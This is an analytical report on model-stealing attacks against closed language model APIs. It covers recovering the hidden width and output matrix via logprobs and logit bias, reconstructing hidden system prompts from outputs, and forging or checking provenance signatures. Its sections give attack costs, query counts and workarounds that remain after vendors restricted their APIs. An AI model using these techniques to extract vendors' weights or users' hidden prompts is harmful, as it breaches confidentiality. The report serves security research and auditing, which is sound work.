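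All of these costs are for attacks that the team actually ran. OpenAI confirmed that each of the five widths was exactly right, but asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team published the other three because OpenAI had deprecated those models, so disclosure would do no harm. (Deprecated did not mean gone. Babbage-002 was still on OpenAI's price list in September 2025, when Finlayson and colleagues used it for a cost estimate.)

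The paper's introduction gives the cost of finding the width of "gpt-3.5" as under $200, which is the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, cost four times as much for a similar number of queries, probably because each chat request has token overhead.

The published costs don't give away the withheld widths, because the query counts are upper bounds rounded to a single digit.

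### Two matrices and three estimates

The team extracted the output matrix *W* from only two of the five models:

| Model | Extracted? | RMS error | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | yes | 0.0005 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | yes | 0.0007 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | no | none | under 4 million (estimate) | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | none | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
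| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | no | none | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not implement the attack on the last three models, to keep the weights secure. They estimated the costs from each model's width and how the cost should scale. They write in one sentence that the layer-stealing attack worked on all five models, but this conflicts with their own results table. Their abstract and post report recovering the matrices of only ada and babbage. The headline cost of under $20 is for those two models and matches their individual costs of $4 and $12. The abstract's other figure, under $2,000 for the whole matrix of "gpt-3.5-turbo", is the estimate for the instruct model.

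The query counts for ada and babbage are plausible. If ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as GPT-2 does, then 1,024 full outputs at four scores per position take 12.8 million positions. Babbage, which is twice as wide, takes 25.6 million. But the figure of "under 4 million" for babbage-002 can't be right, and is probably a misprint for 40 million. Even with a vocabulary of only 50,000, a width of 1,536 would take about 19 million positions.

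The errors are similar to those for the two GPT-2 models and roughly ten times those for the Pythia models. This may reflect the size of the weights, since GPT-3 has almost the same architecture as GPT-2. The errors are about 40 times smaller for ada and 29 times smaller for babbage than the baseline of 0.02 for a randomly initialized model, but this comparison is rough because the baseline comes from the tests on open models. The introduction also gives a "mean squared error" of 10⁻⁴, but the squares of the errors in the table are below 10⁻⁶.

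The $2,000 and $8,000 figures are harder to assess because nobody has reported carrying out those extractions. The $2,000 figure is within the range that Finlayson and colleagues estimated for a similar model, but both teams were extrapolating, so their agreement shows only that they made similar assumptions.

### What OpenAI's confirmation adds

Someone measuring a closed model from outside can estimate its hidden dimension from a drop in the singular values but has no way to check the estimate. Weak directions can make it too low, and corrupted outputs can make it too high. OpenAI's confirmation rules out both errors for these five models.

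The confirmation also tests the whole procedure under real conditions. The researchers could read logits directly from open models, but here they had to reconstruct them from rounded logprobs, using a commercial API to a model running on OpenAI's hardware. They got the exact width in all five cases, which is good evidence that the reconstruction doesn't introduce enough error to matter.

The results for ada and babbage have a further check, because the error figures came from comparing the recovered weights with the true weights, which only OpenAI had.

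Readers still have to take some of this on trust. One author worked at OpenAI, the company's confirmation was made public only through the paper, and the paper gives no number for the gpt-3.5-turbo models that others could test. But OpenAI had little to gain from confirming a successful attack on its own product, so a false confirmation seems unlikely. The evidence comes from a single vendor, however, and the only matrices recovered were those of two small, old models.

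### An outside estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues measured a different version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, between 1 and 19 February 2024, without OpenAI's help. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, sorting them by which copy of the model had answered. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They concluded that the width was at most about that size, and then guessed that it was 4,096. The guess assumes that OpenAI chose a power of two and that several hundred outputs were corrupted. If the width is 4,096, between 504 and 554 outputs, or about one in every eleven or twelve, must have been corrupted to explain where the drop was observed.

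A low error rate could corrupt one output in twelve. The method yields three scores per response, and an output needs scores for more than 4,650 tokens to show a drop there, so each output combines at least 1,550 responses. One bad response in about 18,000, such as one sorted into the wrong group, would therefore be enough. The width of the drop also suggests noise, since readings for the open models had a margin of one or two.

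The assumption about powers of two is weaker. Ada and babbage fit it, but babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is three times 512. The observed range includes 4,608, which is also a multiple of 512. A model with that width and no corrupted outputs would explain the measurement just as well, and arguably more simply.

Finlayson and colleagues could have tested these explanations by repeating the count with fewer outputs. If the true width were 4,096 and bad outputs had arrived at a steady rate, the first 5,000 outputs would have shown a drop near 4,520, whereas a true width of 4,608 would have left the drop where it was. Without this test, the data support an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 remains a reasonable guess. Even the upper limit assumes that no weak directions were lost in the rounding.

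Carlini and colleagues' results can't settle the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI confirmed widths only for the instruct and 1106 models, and those numbers are secret. Finlayson and colleagues also warn that gpt-3.5-turbo may have changed size over time. It would therefore be wrong to cite OpenAI's confirmation in support of 4,096, or to treat the gap between 4,096 and 4,600 as a disagreement between the two teams.

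### Disclosure

According to their post, Carlini and colleagues built a working version of the attack in November 2023. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. After the standard 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The team then released the paper, which later appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

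OpenAI approved the tests in advance, helped confirm the results and asked the researchers to keep the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths private. The researchers then deleted all the data from the attack. When they later devised a test for telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm, they could run it on the logprobs from ada and babbage but not on those from the gpt-3.5 models, which they had already deleted. Nobody can reanalyze the original data now, and the API that produced it now behaves differently. The researchers published code for trying their logprob-free attacks without querying any API.

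Carlini and colleagues defend publishing the attack by arguing that the vulnerability exists whether or not they report it, and they hope that early documentation will help vendors secure future systems. They also argue that someone else would have found the attack anyway, and the dates support this. Finlayson and colleagues were collecting outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, during the 90-day disclosure period and before OpenAI's fix, so at least one other group already had a working version.

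The argument applies to the method but not the numbers. Carlini and colleagues published the attack but withheld the widths that OpenAI considered sensitive. As a result, the public has an uncertain width for gpt-3.5-turbo from Finlayson and colleagues, while the confirmed widths remain private.

### Later closed models

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no credible width estimate for any later closed model, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues examined closed models but inferred only their number formats, and Chen and Gong recovered an output matrix only from a small pretrained model.

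The most direct recent attempt is *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the logprob of each emitted token. In tests on 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096, the method found the exact width for four of them and came within 10% for twelve. Its average error was 23%, which is too large to distinguish 4,096 from 4,608, the two candidates for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

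Cost is the other obstacle. The median budget was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues spent $800 on the most expensive width they recovered. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient attacks may exist, and they suspect that the models with the largest errors (49% to 64%) needed more samples. They report no results for a closed model.

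Other researchers have estimated how many parameters closed models have. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds from how accurately models reproduce well-known texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the number from how many obscure facts a model can recall, after calibrating the test on open models. Neither method gives the hidden dimension, because a wide model with few layers can have as many parameters as a narrow model with many.

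## What the recovered information is good for

An attacker who recovers a model's output matrix gets less than 2% of its weights, if LLaMA 7B is typical, and knows them only up to an unknown mixing of the columns. Full outputs have proved more useful, because attackers can use them to reconstruct hidden prompts and auditors can use them to check which model a company is serving.

### Estimating a model's size

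Outsiders mostly want the width because it helps them estimate the number of weights. Carlini and colleagues describe the two as often correlated. A standard transformer layer of width *h* has about 12 × *h*² weights, with 4 × *h*² in attention and 8 × *h*² in the feed-forward sublayer, so wider layers have more weights. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 12 × 4,096² × 32, or about 6.4 billion weights.

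Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of 4,096. Most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably has about 7 billion active weights (those used for any one token). A very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse.

A model's width doesn't determine its number of layers, so an estimate of its size from width alone can be wrong. GPT-2 XL is narrower than Pythia-1.4B (1,600 against 2,048) but has slightly more weights because it has 48 layers instead of 24. The width of gpt-3.5-turbo is also uncertain. If it is 4,608, a model with the usual proportions would have nearly 9 billion active weights instead of 7 billion.

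Finlayson and colleagues add that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, which has many alternative feed-forward sublayers in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, both have a width of 2,880, but one has about 21 billion weights and the other about 117 billion. They use about 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion of those weights, respectively, for each token. Scaling down from 7 billion weights at a width of 4,096 gives 3.5 billion, which is reasonably close to the number of active weights in each model but far below the totals.

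A change in the width is more informative than a single measurement. Finlayson and colleagues suggest measuring it repeatedly, so that customers would notice if a vendor replaced a model with a larger or smaller one under the same name.

### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Companies that build products on language models often put secret instructions ahead of the customer's text. The model's scores depend on the whole prompt, so they may contain enough information to reconstruct it.

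Morris and colleagues first tested how long a word continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later positions. The effect on likely tokens can fade with distance, but many of the stored bits still differed, because much of the information is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

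They then trained a second network, with 222 million weights, on 2.3 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from the full output it produced. On new prompts, the network reconstructed 27% exactly from the outputs of the base version of Llama 2 7B and 23% from those of the chat version. A similar network given only the model's text answers reconstructed none exactly. Many of the failures were close. A question about whether *Of Mice and Men* had won Steinbeck the Nobel Prize was reconstructed as one about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* had won the Pulitzer. Reconstruction was poor unless the network was given almost the entire distribution.

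This network read the output at only one position, since a full output for Llama 2 has 32,000 entries per position. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, by a team that included Finlayson and Morris, uses the softmax bottleneck to read more positions. About *h* logprobs determine all the others, so its method, PILS, stores roughly 4,096 numbers per position and gives the network many positions at once. Later positions help because a model's answer often repeats or paraphrases parts of the prompt that did not affect its first word. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the answer reached "fear".

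The table shows how many prompts each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The networks were trained on general instructions, so the code prompts and the conversations (from a dataset Anthropic published) test them on unfamiliar material.

| Method | Instructions | Code prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best request to repeat the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text answers only (output-to-prompt) | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
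| Morris and colleagues, tuned for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS, 1 position | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one position, PILS does about as well on instructions as the method that reads the full output, which suggests that the short form loses nothing important. The gain comes from using more positions, which the short form makes practical. The paper's main reported improvement, from 17% to 60%, is for code prompts, and the 17% is the result for the method that reads only text. On conversations, PILS still fails for seven prompts in eight.

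Other results in the paper make the attack look less threatening. Asking the base version of Llama 2 to repeat its prompt worked better than PILS on unfamiliar material, with 61.5% against 48.1% for code and 64.5% against 35.4% for conversations. The scores for asking directly come from the best of 20 such requests, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, but a real attacker could also try all 20. Llama 3 Instruct resisted PILS better than Llama 2 Chat, and the researchers suspect this is because of its more thorough safety training.

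The hidden instructions that companies most want to protect were also much harder to recover. On two collections of these system messages, PILS scored 38% and 34%, compared with 89% on ordinary instructions. The score combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens recovered. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%.

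An attacker would also have to train a new network for each target. On the same measure, a PILS network trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored 84% on that model but 47% on the 13B version and 38% on Mistral 7B. Output-to-prompt, which uses only text, scored 61% on Mistral 7B.

Training PILS on a closed model's outputs would be expensive. The training set of 2 million prompts, with 16 positions each, requires 32 million outputs. For gpt-3.5-turbo, at about 4,600 scores per output and four scores per request, collecting them would take 37 billion requests. These would cost at least $180,000 at the price Finlayson and colleagues used in 2024, and probably much more, because that price assumes one-token prompts. The PILS researchers ran it only on open models, whose outputs they could generate themselves.

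Attackers can learn simpler facts about a hidden input from partial outputs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three open vision-language models computer-generated pictures of colored shapes and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They trained linear classifiers to predict other properties of the picture from the logits of the one-word answer.

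With only the 20 highest logits visible, as in many commercial APIs, the classifiers identified the object's color correctly 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, against 12% for guessing. They identified its shape 62% to 73% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Every question mentioned the shape and some also mentioned the color, but the classifiers also beat chance on many properties that the question left out. They could recover almost nothing about the other objects in the picture from the top 20 logits. With about 200 logits, they identified the color as accurately as classifiers that read the model's internal vectors.

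The classifiers did better than guessing after as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy leveled off after around 5,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues used neither logit bias nor a recovered output matrix, so this leak doesn't depend on the methods in this report.

### Training a copy, and what the matrix adds

Someone imitating a model could use the recovered matrix as the last layer of the copy. The unknown mixing of the columns wouldn't matter much, because the rest of the copy could learn hidden vectors that fit the mixed matrix. But the matrix doesn't show how to build the other layers, and an open model with a similar vocabulary would already provide a reasonable last layer.

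Full outputs may help more. People usually imitate a model by distillation, which means training a copy on the original's answers. Morris and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and colleagues (2023) suggesting that imitation may reproduce a model's style without its knowledge. A full output gives the model's probability for every possible next token, so it should teach a copy more than a single sampled token does. But Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each full output from gpt-3.5-turbo takes 800 requests, even after the attacker has collected the output space, and the same requests could fetch 800 ordinary one-token answers. Neither 2024 team tested which would teach a copy more. Carlini and colleagues list it as an open question whether their attack threatens developers more than distillation already does.

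The matrix alone does reveal some things about the model. In the toy model, B's row (0, 1) is halfway between C's row (1, 1) and E's row (−1, 1), so B's logit is always the average of the other two. B can therefore never beat both, and greedy decoding never picks it except in a tie. The same is true of A, whose row is half of D's plus a quarter each of C's and E's. Finlayson and colleagues call such tokens unargmaxable. They point out that the recovered matrix is enough to find them, because mixing the columns preserves these relations between rows. An attacker might use these tokens to provoke unexpected behavior, but the opportunity is probably small, since Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), whom they cite, found that such tokens are rare in practice.

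### Identifying a model by its output space

The output space depends only on *W*, so it can identify a model. Suppose a vendor retrains the toy model and D's row changes from (2, −1) to (2, −0.9). For the hidden vector (1, 2), D's logit is 0.2, while A and B still have 1 and 2. In the old model, D's logit always equaled 2A − B, which would be 0 here, so this one output cannot have come from the old model.

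For a real model, an auditor collects enough outputs to span the output space, then finds the combination of them closest to the output being tested. If that output came from the same model, the difference is almost zero. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70m, which has published weights from many points in training. They took an output from the snapshot at step 120,000 and compared it with the output spaces of other snapshots and similar models. It fit only the output space of its own snapshot, not even those of the snapshots immediately before and after.

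Accidental matches are very unlikely. Pythia-70m's output space has 512 dimensions out of about 50,000, and two unrelated spaces of that size share only the zero point. But neighboring snapshots are closely related, so their spaces differ by only a slight tilt. Finlayson and colleagues could detect this tilt because they had the models' exact scores. Rounded scores from a commercial API might hide a small enough update.

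The test works even if the auditor doesn't know the prompt. A hidden prompt changes the hidden vector but not *W*, so the output stays in the same space. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this to catch companies that sell access to an open model in breach of its license and disguise it with a hidden prompt. This would be cheap because the suspected model's weights are public, so the auditor can compute its output space without any requests. For a model with a width of 4,096, a little over 4,100 scores for a single prompt are enough. Getting them takes about 1,050 requests with the reference-token method, which would cost about half a cent at the 2024 price.

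Finlayson and colleagues warn that a mismatch proves nothing, because the company may have fine-tuned the model slightly to avoid detection. A match shows only that two models share an output matrix, so any fine-tuned version that leaves *W* unchanged would match just as well as the original.

### Detecting updates

An auditor who repeats the measurement over time can learn what kind of change a vendor has made. Finlayson and colleagues give these interpretations:

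| Scores for a fixed prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left *W* alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | Low-rank update |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

Variation in scores between copies of a model can look like the change in the second row, so the auditor first has to know how much variation is normal.

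The third row concerns LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model with less compute. LoRA keeps the original weights *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving *W* + *AB*, where *AB* has a small rank *r*. Finlayson and colleagues propose collecting outputs before and after the update and looking for a pair of matrices that differ by such a product. They did not demonstrate the idea and left the search for an efficient algorithm to future work.

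Counting directions might be enough to distinguish a low-rank update from full fine-tuning. Suppose an update changes D's row in the toy model from (2, −1) to (3, −1), a rank-1 change. Outputs satisfy D = 2A − B before the update and D = 3A − B after it, and both sets satisfy C + E = 2B. Together they span three directions, whereas full retraining would usually give four. In general, a low-rank update to *W* gives at most *h* + *r* directions, and full fine-tuning gives up to 2*h*. For a width of 4,096, a rank-16 update gives at most 4,112 directions, and full fine-tuning gives up to 8,192.

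It is uncertain whether this works on a live API. A small update produces weak new directions that rounding could hide, and fine-tuners often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, which leaves *W* unchanged. The auditor also needs outputs collected before the update. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar use for attackers, who could learn how a vendor's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the last layer changes.

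### Why the ellipsoid is harder to forge

An auditor may also want to know whether someone has made up an output and attributed it to a model. The output space doesn't help with this, because anyone who has recovered it can make up new outputs that lie in it. For example, adding the toy outputs for (1, 2) and (2, 1) gives logits of 3, 3, 6, 3 and 0 for A to E. These satisfy both of the toy model's rules, D = 2A − B and C + E = 2B, although the model never produced them.

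The final normalization provides a stricter test. With all hidden vectors at length √5, the toy model's logits also satisfy 5C² − 2CD + 2D² = 45. The fabricated output gives 5 × 36 − 2 × 18 + 2 × 9 = 162, so it fails. Finlayson and colleagues call this constraint an ellipse signature. A forger with too few genuine outputs can't tell which of the many ellipsoids that fit them is right. They know of no way to forge the signature without first fitting the ellipsoid, and fitting it is impractical for large models.

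The researchers tested the signature in 2025 on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. These models mostly have different vocabularies, so the researchers used the tokens common to all of them to project each model's outputs onto the others' output spaces, which amounts to forging the linear signature. They then used each model's true weights to undo the stretching by its last layer, which should bring genuine outputs back to a sphere of radius 1. In every case, the outputs landed closest to the sphere, by several orders of magnitude, when the weights were those of the model that had produced them. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its own second-to-last snapshot.

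The researchers had the weights of all the models, so this shows that someone who knows the ellipsoid can check outputs reliably. It is weaker evidence that the check would catch forgers, because the researchers did not try to make the projected outputs land on the target's ellipsoid.

A forger with access to the checking service could make such an attempt without fitting anything. Multiplying the fabricated toy output by 0.527 reduces 162 to 45, and the output then passes. The forger doesn't know 0.527 but can try many values. Within the output space the ellipsoid is a single equation, so it constrains only one number. Real checks must allow a small error, since scores are rounded and genuine outputs lie slightly inside the surface. If the service accepted errors of one part in a thousand, roughly a thousand guesses would probably be enough. The service would therefore have to limit how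 many guesses each person can submit.

### A protocol for proving where an output came from

Finlayson and colleagues compare the signature to a message authentication code, in which two parties share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag for each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to confirm that the message is genuine. In the paper's protocol, the ellipsoid is the key, and a model's logprobs contain both the message and the tag.

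One proposed use is in legal disputes, where the law would require vendors to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the vendor denied that its model produced it, the third party would check whether the logprobs lie on the ellipsoid. The check requires the parameters of the last layer but not the prompt or the rest of the model. The third party could also forge outputs, so a court would have to trust it.

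Each check covers a single token, so a different kind of fraud is still possible. Someone could save many genuine outputs and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. The researchers suggest that the vendor could keep a database of every output, though this might be too expensive, or that the third party could use a network that recovers prompts from outputs. Each output contains traces of the text before it, so the network should show that the spliced sequence is implausible.

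The greatest practical obstacle is that the protocol needs thousands of logprobs. A user who saved only the text of a harmful answer can't run the check, and even 20 logprobs per token are far fewer than the *h* or more it requires. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major vendor whose API gave access to logprobs, and only for a few models and with workarounds. Google's Gemini API also returns logprobs, but only for the top few tokens.

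The signature is also easy to remove. Any change to the outputs or the last layer breaks it, and even a different temperature shrinks or stretches the ellipsoid, so the third party has to know the setting. A vendor could avoid responsibility by slightly altering its scores before sending them. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and they also point out that the difficulty of fitting the ellipsoid grows only polynomially with the width, much more slowly than cryptographers require. They note that a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, gives much stronger guarantees but makes running the model take far more computation.

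### Weighing harm against benefit

Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last layer. They considered it an important precedent because nobody had extracted precise information from a deployed transformer before. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits of their methods outweigh the harm to vendors, so vendors need not change their APIs.

Later evidence mostly supports Carlini and colleagues' view of the layer itself. The prompt-recovery attack depends on *W* having few columns, but it doesn't use the recovered matrix. The uses that need the matrix, identifying models and detecting updates, help customers more than attackers. The attack has also been a less alarming precedent than it might have been, because Khilar's toy experiments suggest that logits may not contain enough information to recover the layer below.

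Finlayson and colleagues gave several reasons for expecting little harm. They argued that a competitor can't use the width to improve its own model, which still seems right. They also argued that prompt recovery and model copying were known threats that their shortcuts only made more efficient. The prompt-recovery results weaken the second argument, because efficiency made it possible to read 64 positions instead of one, and exact recovery of code prompts rose from 8% to 60%. All three researchers were on the team that reported these results, which in 2025 called next-token probabilities "a considerably more vulnerable attack surface" than people had known. Their 2024 assessment therefore underestimated this harm, although the team didn't show the attack working on a closed model.

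The evidence for the benefits has the same limitation. The researchers ran the identification tests on open models whose weights they had, and they only proposed the LoRA test. The only result they reported for a closed model was an ambiguous estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their argument that audits build trust is reasonable, but they did not report an audit that caught a vendor making an unannounced change.

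Auditors and attackers also both need an API to return scores for thousands of tokens per prompt, so a vendor that blocks one group blocks the other. A vendor could give full outputs to a chosen auditor under contract and withhold them from everyone else. That would keep much of the benefit and remove most of the risk, but customers would have to trust the auditor, and Finlayson and colleagues wanted customers to be able to check for themselves.

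## How vendors changed their APIs and what is still exposed

OpenAI removed one way to get token scores in 2023, before Carlini and colleagues had warned anyone about their attack. OpenAI and Google each removed another in early 2024, after the researchers disclosed it. These changes made recovering a model's last layer more expensive but not impossible.

### Prompt echo in 2023

OpenAI's older text-completion service had an "echo" setting that returned the prompt along with the generated text. Customers who also asked for logprobs got them for the prompt's tokens, so they could measure how predictable a text was to the model. Developers used this to compare wordings for a classifier prompt and to check whether a model had memorized a copyrighted passage. An attacker could also use it to get logprobs at every position of one long prompt.

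According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings in the same request in 2023, though customers could still use either one alone. Posts on OpenAI's developer forum date the change to October for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and suggest that the older base models still accepted both together. Carlini and colleagues sent their warnings in December, so the warnings did not prompt the change.

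Attackers lost little from the change. Before it, a 50-token prompt used 58 tokens, including seven of overhead and one of output, and gave about 200 scores. Forcing the model to repeat a token 50 times also uses 58 tokens and gives 200 scores. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, and the repeated prompts vary less, but Carlini and colleagues still measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200. Customers who wanted to score their own text had no similarly easy substitute.

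### Logit bias and logprobs in 2024

According to the post by Carlini and colleagues, Google limited customers' ability to combine logprobs with logit bias, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers don't describe exactly how Google restricted this. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

OpenAI's change is easier to reconstruct because it broke customers' programs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had given certain tokens a bias of 100 to fill the list of top logprobs with them. After 3 March the bias still influenced which token the model emitted, but it no longer affected the listed logprobs. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another developer wanted to drop some tokens from the list and sample from the rest, and a reply reported that this had stopped working as of 4 March. In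 *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a forum member attributed the change to the paper by Carlini and colleagues. None of these people spoke for OpenAI, but the dates they reported match the researchers' dates.

According to OpenAI's current API reference, the model adds the bias to the logits before sampling. The entries for the two settings don't mention that the returned logprobs exclude the bias.

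In the toy model, suppose a tester sends the prompt with hidden vector (1, 2) to a top-2 API that uses greedy decoding, with a bias of 5 on token D. The tester can tell from the response which attack methods will work. Carlini and colleagues measured the request counts, and the first count assumes five visible logprobs.

| Emitted token | Listed logprobs | Best known method | Requests per score |
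|---|---|---|---|
| D | D −0.200, C −2.200 | Reference token | 0.25 |
| D | C −0.524, B −1.524 | Search on emitted tokens | 3.7 |
| D | None | Search on emitted tokens | 3.7 |
| C | C −0.524, B −1.524 | No exact method known | none |

OpenAI's change moved its API from the first row of the table to the second. An attacker then needs about 15 times as many requests per score, though Carlini and colleagues put the difference in cost at ten times. The gap in tokens may be much wider. The forced-repetition method uses 0.29 tokens per score because each request covers many positions. If a search request yields only one useful output token and has the same overhead, it uses nine tokens per request, or about 33 per score, which is more than a hundred times as many.

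The costs are still modest. For a model of width 4,096, at the price per request that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2024, the cost of measuring the width rises from about $21 to $310, and the cost of collecting the whole output space rises from $512 to about $7,600.

OpenAI lengthened its list of logprobs from five to 20 at about the same time. Under the old rules, this would have let the reference-token method recover 19 scores per request instead of four. Without a bias, the longer list reveals little about the model's width. It gives 19 gaps between logits for each prompt, and a model of width 19 can generally fit any collection of such gaps, because each new prompt brings a new hidden vector with 19 adjustable numbers. The list also shows that all the unlisted tokens scored lower, but that information is much harder to use.

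### Relying on cost

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI had made its change on the assumption that searching on emitted tokens is too inefficient to be worthwhile. They considered this assumption weak because one attacker could collect the output space and publish it for others to reuse.

Finlayson and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 in February 2024, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 23 October 2026. If the weights behind that name never change, an output space published in early 2024 would stay useful for more than two and a half years.

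Monitoring and rate limits protect the full matrix better than the width. To get the matrix at a width of 4,096, collecting the output space by searching on emitted tokens takes about 1.5 billion requests. A vendor would have a good chance of noticing that many, and its rate limits would slow them down. Finding the width takes about 62 million requests, which several accounts could share over a few weeks, and the $310 cost would not deter a competitor.

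The restriction has even less effect on the cheapest audit, which checks whether a company is secretly serving an open model. If the company's API separates logit bias from logprobs, the auditor needs about 15,000 requests instead of about 1,025 to collect the roughly 4,100 scores required, and the price rises from half a cent to about eight cents.

### What vendors offer in October 2026

The table shows the latest evidence for each vendor.

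| Vendor and models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models without reasoning | Up to 20 per position, unaffected by bias | −100 to 100 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | Reportedly rejected | Reportedly rejected | 2026 |
| Google, Gemini | Top few tokens | Unconfirmed | 2025 |
| Anthropic | None | Never offered | Logprobs 2025, bias 2024 |

The table conflicts with the 2025 statement by Finlayson and colleagues that OpenAI was the only major provider still giving access to logprobs. Taken literally, the statement was wrong, because Google was documenting logprobs for Gemini that year. It makes more sense if it refers to the access their ellipsoid test requires, which is logprobs for thousands of chosen tokens rather than the top few. Read literally, it would also mean that xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek returned no logprobs in 2025, but since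 it was wrong about Google, it is weak evidence about those three, and the table omits them. A tester can classify any of them by checking how its API responds to a bias, as in the toy example.

The entry for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write hidden intermediate text before they answer, is also less certain than the one above it. Third-party documentation lists logprobs, top logprobs and logit bias as unsupported by these models. In its own reference, OpenAI says only that support for settings varies between models, especially newer reasoning models, and refers readers to a separate guide. Even if such a model accepted a logit bias, the hidden text would interfere with a search that needs the same logits in every response. The text can differ between identical requests, and then the model computes its first visible token from a different hidden vector each time, so the search would get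 contradictory results.

OpenAI's older chat models are therefore the most exposed, and OpenAI is retiring them. It plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the chat model that Carlini and colleagues measured, on 28 September 2026. GPT-4 and the remaining gpt-3.5-turbo models are scheduled to shut down on the same day in October. OpenAI labels *babbage-002* "deprecated" on its model page. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain on the list, with no shutdown date for their main versions.

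Those two models produce coarser scores than the models they outlast, because they use the BF16 number format that Zhang and colleagues identified. A developer on OpenAI's forum noticed the coarseness in returned logprobs such as −22.125 and −25.5. Coarse logits make each search shorter. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and a range of 100 contains only 800 steps of that size, so ten requests find a token's gap and further requests add no precision.

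But the rounding error in each score is then large, and may hide the drop in the singular values that marks the width. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of open models correctly in a 16-bit format with steps eight times finer than those of BF16, so their result doesn't show whether the drop would be visible for GPT-4o.

It is also unclear whether logit bias still works on these models. One developer reported on the forum that GPT-4o still answered "No" with a bias of 100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No", and that the bias had no effect on GPT-4 and several other models either. If that were generally true, the search on emitted tokens would fail as well, and OpenAI's API would be as closed as one without logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues assumed in 2025 that logit bias still worked, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* relies on it to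 make the model select each target token. According to OpenAI's reference, a bias of 100 or −100 should still force or ban a token. A temporary fault or a mistake in the test may explain the developer's result.

Differences between copies of a model are another obstacle. OpenAI has deprecated its "seed" setting, which was meant to return the same answer to repeated requests but never guaranteed it. OpenAI also used to include a fingerprint in each response so that customers could spot changes in its systems. Balanced biases are the fastest way to search using emitted tokens, but they handle inconsistent responses worst.

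### Removing logit bias

Removing logit bias is the most reliable restriction vendors can impose without changing the model. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias.

If vendors removed logit bias, customers would lose a legitimate way to block unwanted words, keep answers in a set format, steer the style of a text and imitate the effect of further training. Finlayson and colleagues thought this could seriously degrade an API.

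That objection has weakened since 2024, at least for controlling output formats. OpenAI's reference now describes structured outputs, which make an answer follow a schema the customer writes, and tools whose input must follow the customer's own grammar. Both control format more reliably than biasing individual tokens. There is no such replacement for using token biases to imitate fine-tuning, and fine-tuning itself is getting harder to buy. In May 2026, OpenAI restricted which organizations can create fine-tuning jobs.

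### Replacing logit bias with a block-list

Carlini and colleagues also propose replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not emit. Customers could still ban tokens, but they could no longer raise a token's logit or lower it slightly. The researchers write that this would prevent their attack, but that is true only if the vendor calculates the logprobs before applying the ban, or doesn't return them.

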